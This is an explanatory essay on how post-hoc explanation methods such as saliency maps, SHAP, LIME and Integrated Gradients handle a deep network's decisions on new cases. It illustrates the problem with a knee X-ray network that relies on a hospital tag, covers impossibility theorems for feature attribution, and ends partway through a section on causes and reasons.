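# Explaining the transfer decisions of deep networks: post-hoc explanation and what human reviewers need

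## What it means to explain a transfer decision

A deep network is a computer model that turns an input, such as an X-ray, into an output, such as a diagnosis, through many layers of simple arithmetic. It learns its rule from examples with known answers, as a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often millions of them, until its outputs fit those answers. A *transfer decision* is a model's output on a case that differs from its training cases, made by applying what it learned from them. Attempts to explain such outputs multiplied once networks grew large, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces much of that work to one question: "Why did my model make this particular decision?" The question matters in practice when someone, such as a radiologist, must accept or reject the output.

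### The knee and the tag

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained to detect knee arthritis in X-rays. A hospital will soon start using the network. The engineer doesn't know that it detects arthritis by relying on a hospital tag that appears in the images.

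A simplified version of the case shows why she might never find out from the network's scores. Let *s* be 1 if the film shows the disease sign in the joint and 0 otherwise. Let *t* be 1 if the film carries the tag and 0 otherwise. Suppose that *s* and *t* always agree in the training data, and that the correct answer is always *s*. Three candidate rules then behave as follows.

| Film | *s* | *t* | Rule "*s*" | Rule "*t*" | Rule "(*s*+*t*)/2" |
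|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, arthritis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training, healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New patient, arthritis, no tag | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New patient, healthy, tag | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

There are infinitely many such rules. For any weight *w* between 0 and 1, the rule *ws* + (1 − *w*)*t* outputs *s* whenever *s* equals *t*. For the new patient, who has arthritis and no tag, it outputs *w*. The training data therefore don't constrain *w*, which alone determines this patient's diagnosis.

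Testing on more films from the same hospital can't distinguish the three rules, because each would score a thousand out of a thousand on a further thousand films. Suppose the rules are then used at a hospital that tags nothing, where 300 of a thousand patients have arthritis. Rule "*s*" is still right every time. Rule "*t*" outputs 0 for everyone, so it is 70% accurate but misses every case of the disease. The mixed rule outputs 0.5 for each of the 300 patients with arthritis. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, like the one between these two hospitals, is called a *distribution shift*.

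D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that perform equally well on new data like the training data. In image, medical and language applications, they found that changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point, could change how the model performed on specially designed tests without changing its accuracy on ordinary test data.

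They distinguish this from a different failure, in which the bad rule fits the data better. Suppose the disease sign were visible on only 90 of every 100 diseased films, while the tag appeared on all 100. Rule "*t*" would then beat rule "*s*" on the training data, and a procedure that rewards fit would favour it. Their real example is a skin-cancer network that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on facts absent from the picture. An engineer in that situation has to give up some measured accuracy to get a sound rule. In the original knee example, she would give up no accuracy because the sound rule scores just as well, but she has no assurance that training gave her that rule.

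A *shortcut* is a feature, like the tag, that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they also apply it to the rule that uses the feature. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task by using shape, location or a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, and when the experimenters moved the objects around, its performance fell to the level of random guessing. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the outcome depends on the network's design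 as well as the data.

No one can tell from the data alone whether a feature counts as a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues, who use the term "spurious signal", leave that judgment to people who know the field. The judgment is easy for a hospital tag but would be harder for, say, a patient's age.

### What an explanation reports

The engineer cannot see the rule, but she can run a procedure to try to recover it. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the model. Many are feature attributions, which score each part of the input for its contribution to the output. For an image, the usual form is a *saliency map*, which shows the scores as a heat map over the pixels.

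An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what the model relied on, whether or not the model was right to rely on it. This definition follows Oh and Jin's *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), which treats faithfulness as a purely descriptive fact about the network. If the network uses rule "*t*", a map that highlights the tag on a tagged film is faithful, and should alarm anyone who sees it. A map that highlights the joint is unfaithful, and dangerous because a radiologist would probably find it reassuring. In the experiments that accompany the knee example, the methods tested did not reliably reveal a shortcut to people who had not been warned of it.

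### Three questions in one word

Suppose the network does use rule "*t*", and it clears the new patient who has arthritis and no tag. Asking why it did so could be a question about the input (what in this film drove the output?), about training (why did the network end up with this rule?) or about grounds (is the rule a good basis for an answer about this patient?). A complete and correct answer to one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered.

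In terms of the input, the network outputs 0 because the film has no tag. The engineer can confirm this by pasting a tag onto the film without changing the joint, which raises the output from 0 to 1. If she instead edits out the disease sign and leaves the tag off, the output stays at 0. Under rule "*s*", adding the tag would change nothing, and removing the sign would lower the output from 1 to 0. Under the mixed rule, each edit would change the output by a half. D'Amour and colleagues call this sort of test a contrastive evaluation because it compares versions of a single case instead of averaging over many.

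The absence of a tag from the film drove the output, so a heat map has no tag to highlight. This explanation makes sense only as a comparison between this film and the same film with a tag.

Information about the hospital may be recoverable from a network's internal state even if the output does not depend on it, so finding the tag inside the network is not enough either. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it, and recommends testing for reliance by altering the suspect cue, keeping the clinical content fixed, and checking whether the prediction changes.

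The question about training needs different evidence. The knee network plausibly learned to use the tag because every diseased film in the archive carried it, because the tag looks much the same on every film while arthritis does not, and because using it never led to an error on the training data. Part of this is a guess, but the engineer could test it by pasting tags at random onto diseased and healthy films alike, training again, and checking whether the network still learns rule "*t*".

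Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, make the same distinction. They write that asking why a model gave a certain output on a certain input is useful for things like product assurance and compliance. But they think a science of AI has to ask why the model developed the behaviour at all, partly because an account of the training process applies to every model that the process produces. This reason also applies to the hospital. A saliency map concerns one network, whereas the finding that the archive ties tags to disease casts doubt on every network trained on it. Biologists have long separated the mechanism of a behaviour from its development, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* applies this distinction to machines. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability work has mostly described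 the mechanisms networks learned and has left open why they form.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) addresses the question experimentally. Researchers varied how strongly particular tokens (the units of text a language model processes) were associated with particular roles in the training data, then tested the models with those associations reversed, like a patient whose sign and tag disagree. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens with fully biased associations failed. Models trained on the same small vocabulary with no bias did well on ordinary tests, and models trained on a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test at every level of bias. Variety in the data seems to have led the models to learn the real rule.

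Breadth may not always help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that have a whole written-out chain of reasoning in context with models that handle one subproblem at a time, and finds that the broader context can make a wrong rule easier to learn than the intended one. This result concerns the amount of context at each step, while the earlier result concerns the range of examples. Still, saying that a network was trained on more does not by itself explain why it acquired its rule.

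Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, ask the even more general question of why deep networks succeed on unseen data at all, when they have enough parameters to memorise their training sets. They attribute this to the statistical structure of natural images. They warn that the features behind this success may not translate into terms people recognise, so an explanation of why networks work in general might do little to help a radiologist judge a single film.

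That leaves grounds, where philosophers distinguish a reason that favours an action from the reason for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason in its favour. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which does nothing to justify it. The same distinction applies to the knee network on every diseased film in the training set. The sign and the tag are both present, and rule "*t*" correctly outputs 1, but the tag was never a good reason for that output.

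The parallel has limits, since a network presumably has no motives. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the problem of how a system without mental states could have reasons. The distinction needed here requires only that what produced an output can differ from what supports it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) already allows for this difference by defining a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision came about. A radiologist could write a sound justification for an arthritis diagnosis by citing the joint, even if the network had reached the same diagnosis through the tag.

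For the new patient, the answer about grounds is roughly that the tag's absence is no evidence about this knee, because the tag comes from one hospital's labelling routine, arthritis does not cause it, and the new hospital does not use it. The network contains none of this information, so someone has to know how hospitals label films. The answer also depends on the hospital. At the original one, rule "*t*" gives correct diagnoses for as long as tag and disease go together. Oh and Jin accept that a good record on a population can justify relying on a model's predictions there without any account of how it works, but the original hospital's record does not cover the new patient.

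### Three senses of generalisation

Transfer decisions are instances of what computer scientists and psychologists call generalisation, and that word is ambiguous too. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) distinguish generalisation as a process, a product and an operator. The process constructs general concepts or rules from examples, or extends and adapts existing ones. The product is the resulting category, rule or model, and the operator is the application of that product to new data. For the knee network, the process is training, the product is rule "*t*", and the operator is the hospital's application of the rule to a new film.

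The question about training concerns the process, and the question about the input concerns the product as it operates on one case. The question about grounds does not fit inside any of the three, because it also depends on the setting the new film came from. Mathematics offers limited help with this question. The established theories that Ilievski and colleagues survey, such as the "probably approximately correct" framework, bound a learned model's errors on new data, but they mostly assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Rule "*t*" would satisfy any such bound at the first hospital, but no guarantees exist in the general case for data from elsewhere.

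This is partly why they hold that people who work with AI must be able to assess its responses and see the rationales behind them. They think that for ordinary teamwork, a model's outputs need only match human concepts, but they ask for more insight into the process when person and model disagree, as when a doctor and a model name different tumour types. The knee example raises some doubt about that division, since the network and the radiologist never disagree at the first hospital.

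The paper, which grew out of a seminar in May 2024, also states that the patterns statistical AI learns still fail on tasks and domains too far from the training data. As a general limit, this claim is now less convincing. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, which he found in collaboration with Anthropic's model Claude. The training data could not have included the proof, because nobody had found it before.

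Medical networks still fail on cases that closely resemble their training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital-specific markers among the features a model may use instead of signs of disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* adds that shortcuts in a large pre-trained model can carry over into the tools built on it. The new knee patient differs from the training patients only by one mark on a film, yet the network fails. Distance from the training data therefore seems to be a poor guide to the risk of failure. It remains unclear which transfers are sound and how anyone could tell in a particular case.

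Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and independent mathematicians ran several checkers over it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof came with no explanatory paper, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), but its correctness does not depend on one. No such checker exists for a diagnosis from a knee X-ray. A hospital can follow its patients and count the errors afterwards, but on the day of the diagnosis the radiologist has the film, the network's output and any explanation that comes with it.

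## How post-hoc explanations are computed and what theorems say about them

Most post-hoc explanations try to identify what in the input film drove the output. To do this, a method has to compare the film with something else, such as a slightly altered copy, a black image or a set of other films. The methods below differ mainly in what they compare the film with, and that choice can completely change the explanation.

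These methods all explain a number, which for a classifier is usually the score that the network computes for one possible answer, such as "arthritis". Below, *F*(*x*) is that score for an input *x*, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the input's features, such as the brightness of each pixel.

### Slopes and paths

The input gradient shows how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a saliency map. They start from a linear model, *F*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A linear function approximates a deep network near any given image, and the weights of that function are the slopes ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ. One backward pass computes all of them. A pixel is bright on the map if a small change to it would change the score a lot.

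The gradient with respect to a feature can be zero even when the output depends on that feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so using it as the explanation gives the feature no credit, although the output would be 0 if *x* were 0.

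Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by choosing a *baseline* input *x*′, such as a black image, and adding up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The resulting scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called *completeness*. Integrated Gradients therefore gives a contrastive explanation, dividing the difference between this film's score and the baseline's score among the pixels. With a black baseline, it addresses why the network gave this score rather than the score of a black image, a question few radiologists would think to ask.

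Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that each uniquely identify the method. Such a proof shows that only one method has certain properties, but not whether a person judging a diagnosis needs them.

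### Dividing the score among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and call the result SHAP. Let *v*(*S*) be the score to expect from the network when only the features in a set *S* are known. The SHAP value of feature *i* is

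φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where *M* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the expected score moves when feature *i* appears, and averaging over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only this one meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output (together with a constant for the starting point), a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

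Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁ because it is the smaller number all along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation splits the credit equally because changing either feature alone from its baseline value leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

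SHAP must also fill in the features that are not yet known, because a network can't run on part of a film. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses values that occur with the known ones (the *conditional* version). To make the calculation easier, they also allow values drawn from other films regardless of the known ones (the *marginal* version). Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and in the knee archive the disease sign and the tag are as dependent as two features can be.

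LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, looks for a simple model *g* that imitates the network around one case. It chooses the *g* that minimises

L(F, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *L* measures how badly *g* matches the network, π gives more weight to inputs close to the case, and Ω penalises complexity. For an image, the procedure cuts the picture into patches, greys out random selections of them, records the network's score for each altered picture, and fits a linear model to those scores using a limited number of patches. The weights of that model are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee show that one particular choice of π and Ω makes this regression return Shapley values, whereas LIME's own choices are rules of thumb.

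Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label. If the network's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will be faithful to it, although users can at least detect this from the quality of the fit.

The knee network makes the differences concrete. Suppose it uses rule "*t*" and clears the new patient, who has the disease sign but no tag. Suppose also that half of the training films show arthritis and that a faint tag would produce a proportionally small output. The methods then give these scores:

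| Method | Disease sign | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with a tag only | 0 | −1 |
| SHAP, marginal | 0 | −0.5 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| LIME, greying out patches | 0 | 0 |

All of these numbers are correct. When the baseline has no tag either, the film and the baseline get the same output, so Integrated Gradients has no difference to divide among the pixels. LIME can grey out parts of the film but can't add a tag to it. An engineer who saw only those two rows would get no hint of the tag. Conditional SHAP gives the disease sign a positive score, although the rule ignores it, because the sign always comes with a tag in the archive and so raises the expected output. Marginal SHAP avoids this by running the network on films that have the sign without the tag, which the archive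 lacks.

Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. They ask researchers to report these choices with every attribution. The table supports this request, since an engineer who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret an attribution of zero.

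### Looking inside the network

Pixels are not always the most useful unit, and two well-known methods work with the network's internal layers instead. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), shows where in an image a network finds patterns that raise the score for a given class. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, called channels, each of which records where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the slope of the class score with respect to every cell in channel *A*ᵏ and averages those slopes into one weight, αₖ. It then adds up the channels according to their weights and sets negative totals to zero:

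map = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

The method drops negative totals because they probably belong to other classes. The map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, and has to be stretched over the whole image. It would not help with the new patient, because a channel that responds to tags is zero everywhere on an untagged film and adds nothing to the map, however large its weight.

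TCAV tests whether a network's output is sensitive to a concept the user chooses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use the example of whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations (the numbers inside the network) at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. For each image, the slope of the zebra score along *v* shows whether a small step towards "striped" would raise that score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which this slope is positive.

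Any random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The knee engineer could test the concept "hospital tag", but she would have to suspect the tag first. She would also need tagged films of healthy knees, because if all her tagged examples showed arthritis, the classifier might learn the direction for the disease instead. And the score would describe how the network treats a whole class of films, so it would not explain the decision about one patient.

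### One explanation, two behaviours

A reviewer may want to use an explanation of one case to predict what the network will do on a slightly different one. Two models with a single feature, *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*², both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. Integrated Gradients and SHAP must both assign the whole difference to the only feature, so its attribution is 1 in both models. But if *x* increases to 1.1, the output of *f* rises to 1.1, while the output of *g* falls to 3.3 − 2.42 = 0.88.

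This happens because *g* rises to 1.125 at *x* = 0.75 and is already falling at *x* = 1. Integrated Gradients adds the rise and the fall together, which gives only the net change. The plain gradient at *x* = 1 does distinguish the two models, since it is 1 for *f* and −1 for *g*. LIME would also distinguish them if it fitted a line to points between 0.9 and 1.1. If it only switched the feature on and off, it would compare *x* = 1 with *x* = 0 and, like SHAP, fail to distinguish them.

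Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem. They treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test, for example of whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray. The null hypothesis is that slightly changing those pixels does not change the score, and the alternative is that it changes the score by at least some amount ε. The user may apply any decision rule, even a partly random one, to the attribution for one case. The rule's *specificity* is its probability of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, and its *sensitivity* is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Each is calculated for the network on which the rule does worst.

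The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP. Complete here means that the scores add up to *F*(*x*) minus the average of *F* over the baseline, which may be one input or many. Linear means that if a model adds together separate functions of separate features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

The class of possible models must also be moderately rich. It has to include models that behave in either of the hypothesised ways near the case and are made of straight pieces further away. Ordinary neural networks of modest size can do this. Finally, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. Under these conditions, for every decision rule,

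specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the explanation and flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof uses linearity to consider one feature alone. Completeness then fixes that feature's attribution at *F*(*x*) minus the average of *F* over the baseline, which depends partly on what the model does far from *x*. So whatever the model does near *x*, one can leave that behaviour unchanged and alter the function further out until the attribution reaches any desired value. If we keep *f* from the example unchanged between 0.9 and 1.1 but bend it elsewhere so that it outputs −4 at the baseline, the attribution rises from 1 to 5.

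We can apply this to a model that doesn't depend on the watermark and to one that does, tilting both until the attribution is 0. The user's rule then receives the same information about each. If it rejects the null hypothesis with probability *h*, it is right about the first model with probability 1 − *h* and about the second with probability *h*. Its specificity is at most 1 − *h* and its sensitivity is at most *h*, so their sum is at most 1.

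### Testing the network directly

A proof that misleading models exist doesn't show that training produces them, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of eight datasets. Five were small tables, on subjects such as wine, credit and abalone, and three were standard sets of small images. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the true effect on the output. They checked whether the attributions could predict both which direction would raise the output and whether the network was especially sensitive to that feature.

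SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was comparable to guessing. The image test was probably harsher than practical use would be, because each feature was a single pixel, while a radiologist would ask about a region.

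Their alternative is to skip the attribution and query the network. To find out whether a feature matters, choose *n* random values for it within a range δ, run the network on each, and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output can never change more than *L* times as fast as the input. Then this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels require roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%, and an X-ray has far more than ten pixels. Far fewer queries are needed when someone has a definite suspicion to test, as when the engineer pastes a tag onto the new patient's film and gets her answer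 with one query.

### Explanations that say what to change

People subject to a network's decisions, such as loan applicants, often want to know what they could change to get a different decision. This is usually called *recourse*. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) assumes that a person can change their features by at most some distance δ and wants a certain improvement. An attribution method is *recourse-sensitive* if it always points towards a change that achieves the improvement, whenever one exists within that distance. It is *robust* if it varies continuously, so that a tiny difference between two people never makes the explanation change abruptly.

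*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* proves that, under mild conditions, for any way of measuring improvement there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both vary continuously with the input and always point towards a sufficient improvement when one is within reach. The model *f*(*x*) = *x*² shows why. Suppose a person can move by up to 1 and wants to raise the output by 0.5. Someone at *x* = −0.5 has to move left, because moving right by 1 only reaches 0.5, where the output is the same. Someone at *x* = 0.5 has to move right. Between −0.25 and 0.25, either direction works. The attribution has to be negative on the left and positive on the right, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in the middle, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work.

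A more practical example came from van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. In the researchers' version, the model accepts a picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. When the two are almost equally bright, darkening either one would help. For such a picture, SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat maps that didn't show how to improve it.

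Counterfactual explanations, which present the nearest input that would get the desired output, always provide recourse if any is available. However, they are not robust, because a small change in the input can reverse the advice. For example, if the model rejects everything inside a circle, two people just on opposite sides of the centre are told to move in opposite directions.

Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when the two conflict, but they also look for ways to avoid the conflict. An explanation could list all the changes that would work, so that neighbouring people get similar lists. It could use more abstract features in which the model is linear. Or the model itself could be simple. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, then each rejected person has exactly one nearest accepted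 point, and pointing to it is both robust and recourse-sensitive. Few deep networks would meet that condition. They warn that even if explanations jump only in the rare places where two options tie, everyone near such a place has a close neighbour with a very different explanation.

The list of options seems the most useful of these for a reviewer, because a radiologist who learned that either of two edits would reverse a diagnosis would know more than one who saw only one of them.

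### How far the theorems reach

Both results concern the worst case. Fokkema and colleagues show that a bad model exists, and the conflict arises only where the useful direction switches. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for every case *x*, but they evaluate a decision rule on the worst model in a large class. A user who knew that training had produced a simpler model could do better. For a linear model with weights *w*ᵢ, marginal SHAP gives each feature *w*ᵢ times the difference between its value and its average, so anyone who knows the average can calculate the weight unless that difference is zero. All the rules in the knee example are linear, which is why some rows of the table were so informative.

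Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem can appear on average even in simple models. They consider the family *ax*ⁿ − *x* at the input *x* = 1, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution. When *n* = 2, *a* = 1 and the baseline is half −0.9 and half 0.9, the model outputs 0 at the input and averages 0.81 over the baseline, so any complete method gives the feature −0.81. But the slope at the input is +1, so raising *x* raises the output. If the baseline has a mean of zero, as the proof assumes, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time across the family. Without that assumption, the figure can be lower. This result and the experiments suggest that the theorem matters for more than strange functions, although eight small datasets are thin evidence about large modern networks.

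The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't both complete and linear, such as the gradient, LIME, Grad-CAM and TCAV. The proof also leaves out conditional SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for it. They prove that, within a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient can be used to determine with perfect sensitivity and specificity whether the output responds to a feature. But the new patient's film differs from a training film by a whole tag, and the slope at one point gives little information about the effect of a change that large. For the other methods, falling outside the theorem only means that nobody has proved them unreliable in this particular way.

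The theorem also assumes that the user has only the attribution for a single case, so it doesn't cover someone who can edit the input and run the network again. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) moves toward that setting by dividing up the change in prediction between two chosen inputs, whereas SHAP explains a prediction against a background. This is closer to what a reviewer of a transfer decision wants to know, provided that someone picks the right second input. Researchers are also starting to test attributions inside language models against measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that SHAP's ranking of internal features disagreed with their measured effects in one model on one task.

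Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, extend the impossibility results to retraining. They proved, and checked in Lean, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by their overall importance to a model can reflect the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every feature in order. If one model relies more on the first of two features and an equally good model relies more on the second, a ranking that reflects each model has to change between them. The paper wrongly describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since marginal SHAP has both.

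The sign and the tag in the knee archive are an extreme example, because rule "*s*" and rule "*t*" fit the films equally well. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie between features whose order remains unstable. If training produced the two rules equally often, the average would rate the sign and the tag equally important. That would be a fair warning about the archive but would misdescribe the one network the hospital is about to use, which relies entirely on the tag.

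## Does a faithful explanation justify trust in a new case?

Oh and Jin argue that a scientist is not entitled to draw conclusions about how the world works just because she has a faithful explanation of a network's output and the network has an excellent record. Their argument concerns researchers who use networks to study things like diseases, brains and markets, but part of it also applies to a radiologist judging a single film.

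### Two checks and what they miss

The argument involves a phenomenon, a model that approximates it, and an explanation that approximates the model. A reliability check compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, and a good result gives the scientist some reason to believe the model's predictions. A faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model, so passing it shows that the explanation describes the model accurately. But she wants to know about the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Neither check uses that structure, and she still wouldn't learn about it from a more accurate model or a more detailed explanation.

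They support this with three cases, in each of which the model matches the world more widely than in the last. The first involves real networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays partly by using markers and image edges. Saliency maps faithfully highlighted these features, but they highlighted the lungs in the same way. Someone had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to see that the markers were a shortcut.

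Tests at new hospitals exposed those networks' shortcuts, so Oh and Jin next imagine a shortcut that holds in every population anyone can test. Their example is the patient's position during the X-ray. If sick patients always lie one way and healthy patients another, a model that relies on position gets the same validation record as one that relies on disease, just as the tag rule matched the sign rule at the first hospital. Testing another population exposes the shortcut if some patients there don't fit this pattern. Otherwise, the validation record is no more informative than before.

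A single patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person would settle the question. By assumption, no such patient turns up, so a researcher would have to create such a case by editing signs of disease into an image while keeping the position fixed, or look for one in a ward that images everyone in the same position. Both approaches require knowledge about the disease or the ward that neither the model's record nor its explanation contains.

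Finally, they consider a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input and uses no shortcut. Even this model may work differently from the phenomenon. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, while another computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and gets the same answer for every *n*. If the phenomenon is a clerk who adds the numbers one by one, a faithful explanation of the second program is false of the clerk. A scientist who happened to have the first program would reach a true belief about the clerk, but only by luck, because her evidence would have looked just as good if she had the second.

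Oh and Jin therefore distinguish two kinds of claim, following the philosopher Emily Sullivan. A *how-actually* explanation identifies the real mechanism, whereas a *how-possibly* explanation proposes one that may be wrong. A faithful explanation of a reliable model isn't enough to establish a how-actually claim. Oh and Jin think that even a how-possibly claim needs some outside support, such as a fit with existing theory or a way to test it. Without that support, we can't tell whether the explanation describes a feature of the disease or an accident of the data.

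### From a theory to a patient

A radiologist needs the right answer about one patient and can do without a theory of the disease. A model that was correct on every input would be right about her patient however it reached its answer, so the example of the two programs gives her no reason to distrust such a model. Oh and Jin object only to drawing conclusions about mechanism from a record of correct answers.

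The example of the patient's position also applies to the radiologist, and it is more worrying for her than for the scientist. She may be examining the kind of patient who never appeared in any study. Even if the network's record were perfect up to that day, she could still be unable to tell from it which feature the network uses.

A faithful explanation would help here, because the radiologist knows that position is not a symptom. If the explanation showed that the output depended on position, she would have good reason to disregard the output. If it showed that the output depended on the lungs, she would have a weaker reason to trust it. That would rule out one source of error, but the network might still have misjudged what the lungs show. Grote (2023) notes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a saliency map directs clinicians to a region without helping them interpret it. So a faithful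 explanation can more easily undermine trust in an output than justify it.

Even the negative use depends on what the radiologist knows. Medical knowledge is incomplete, and Grote points out that a clinician who sees an unexpected region highlighted may be unable to tell an artefact from a real pattern that doctors have missed.

### Causes and reasons

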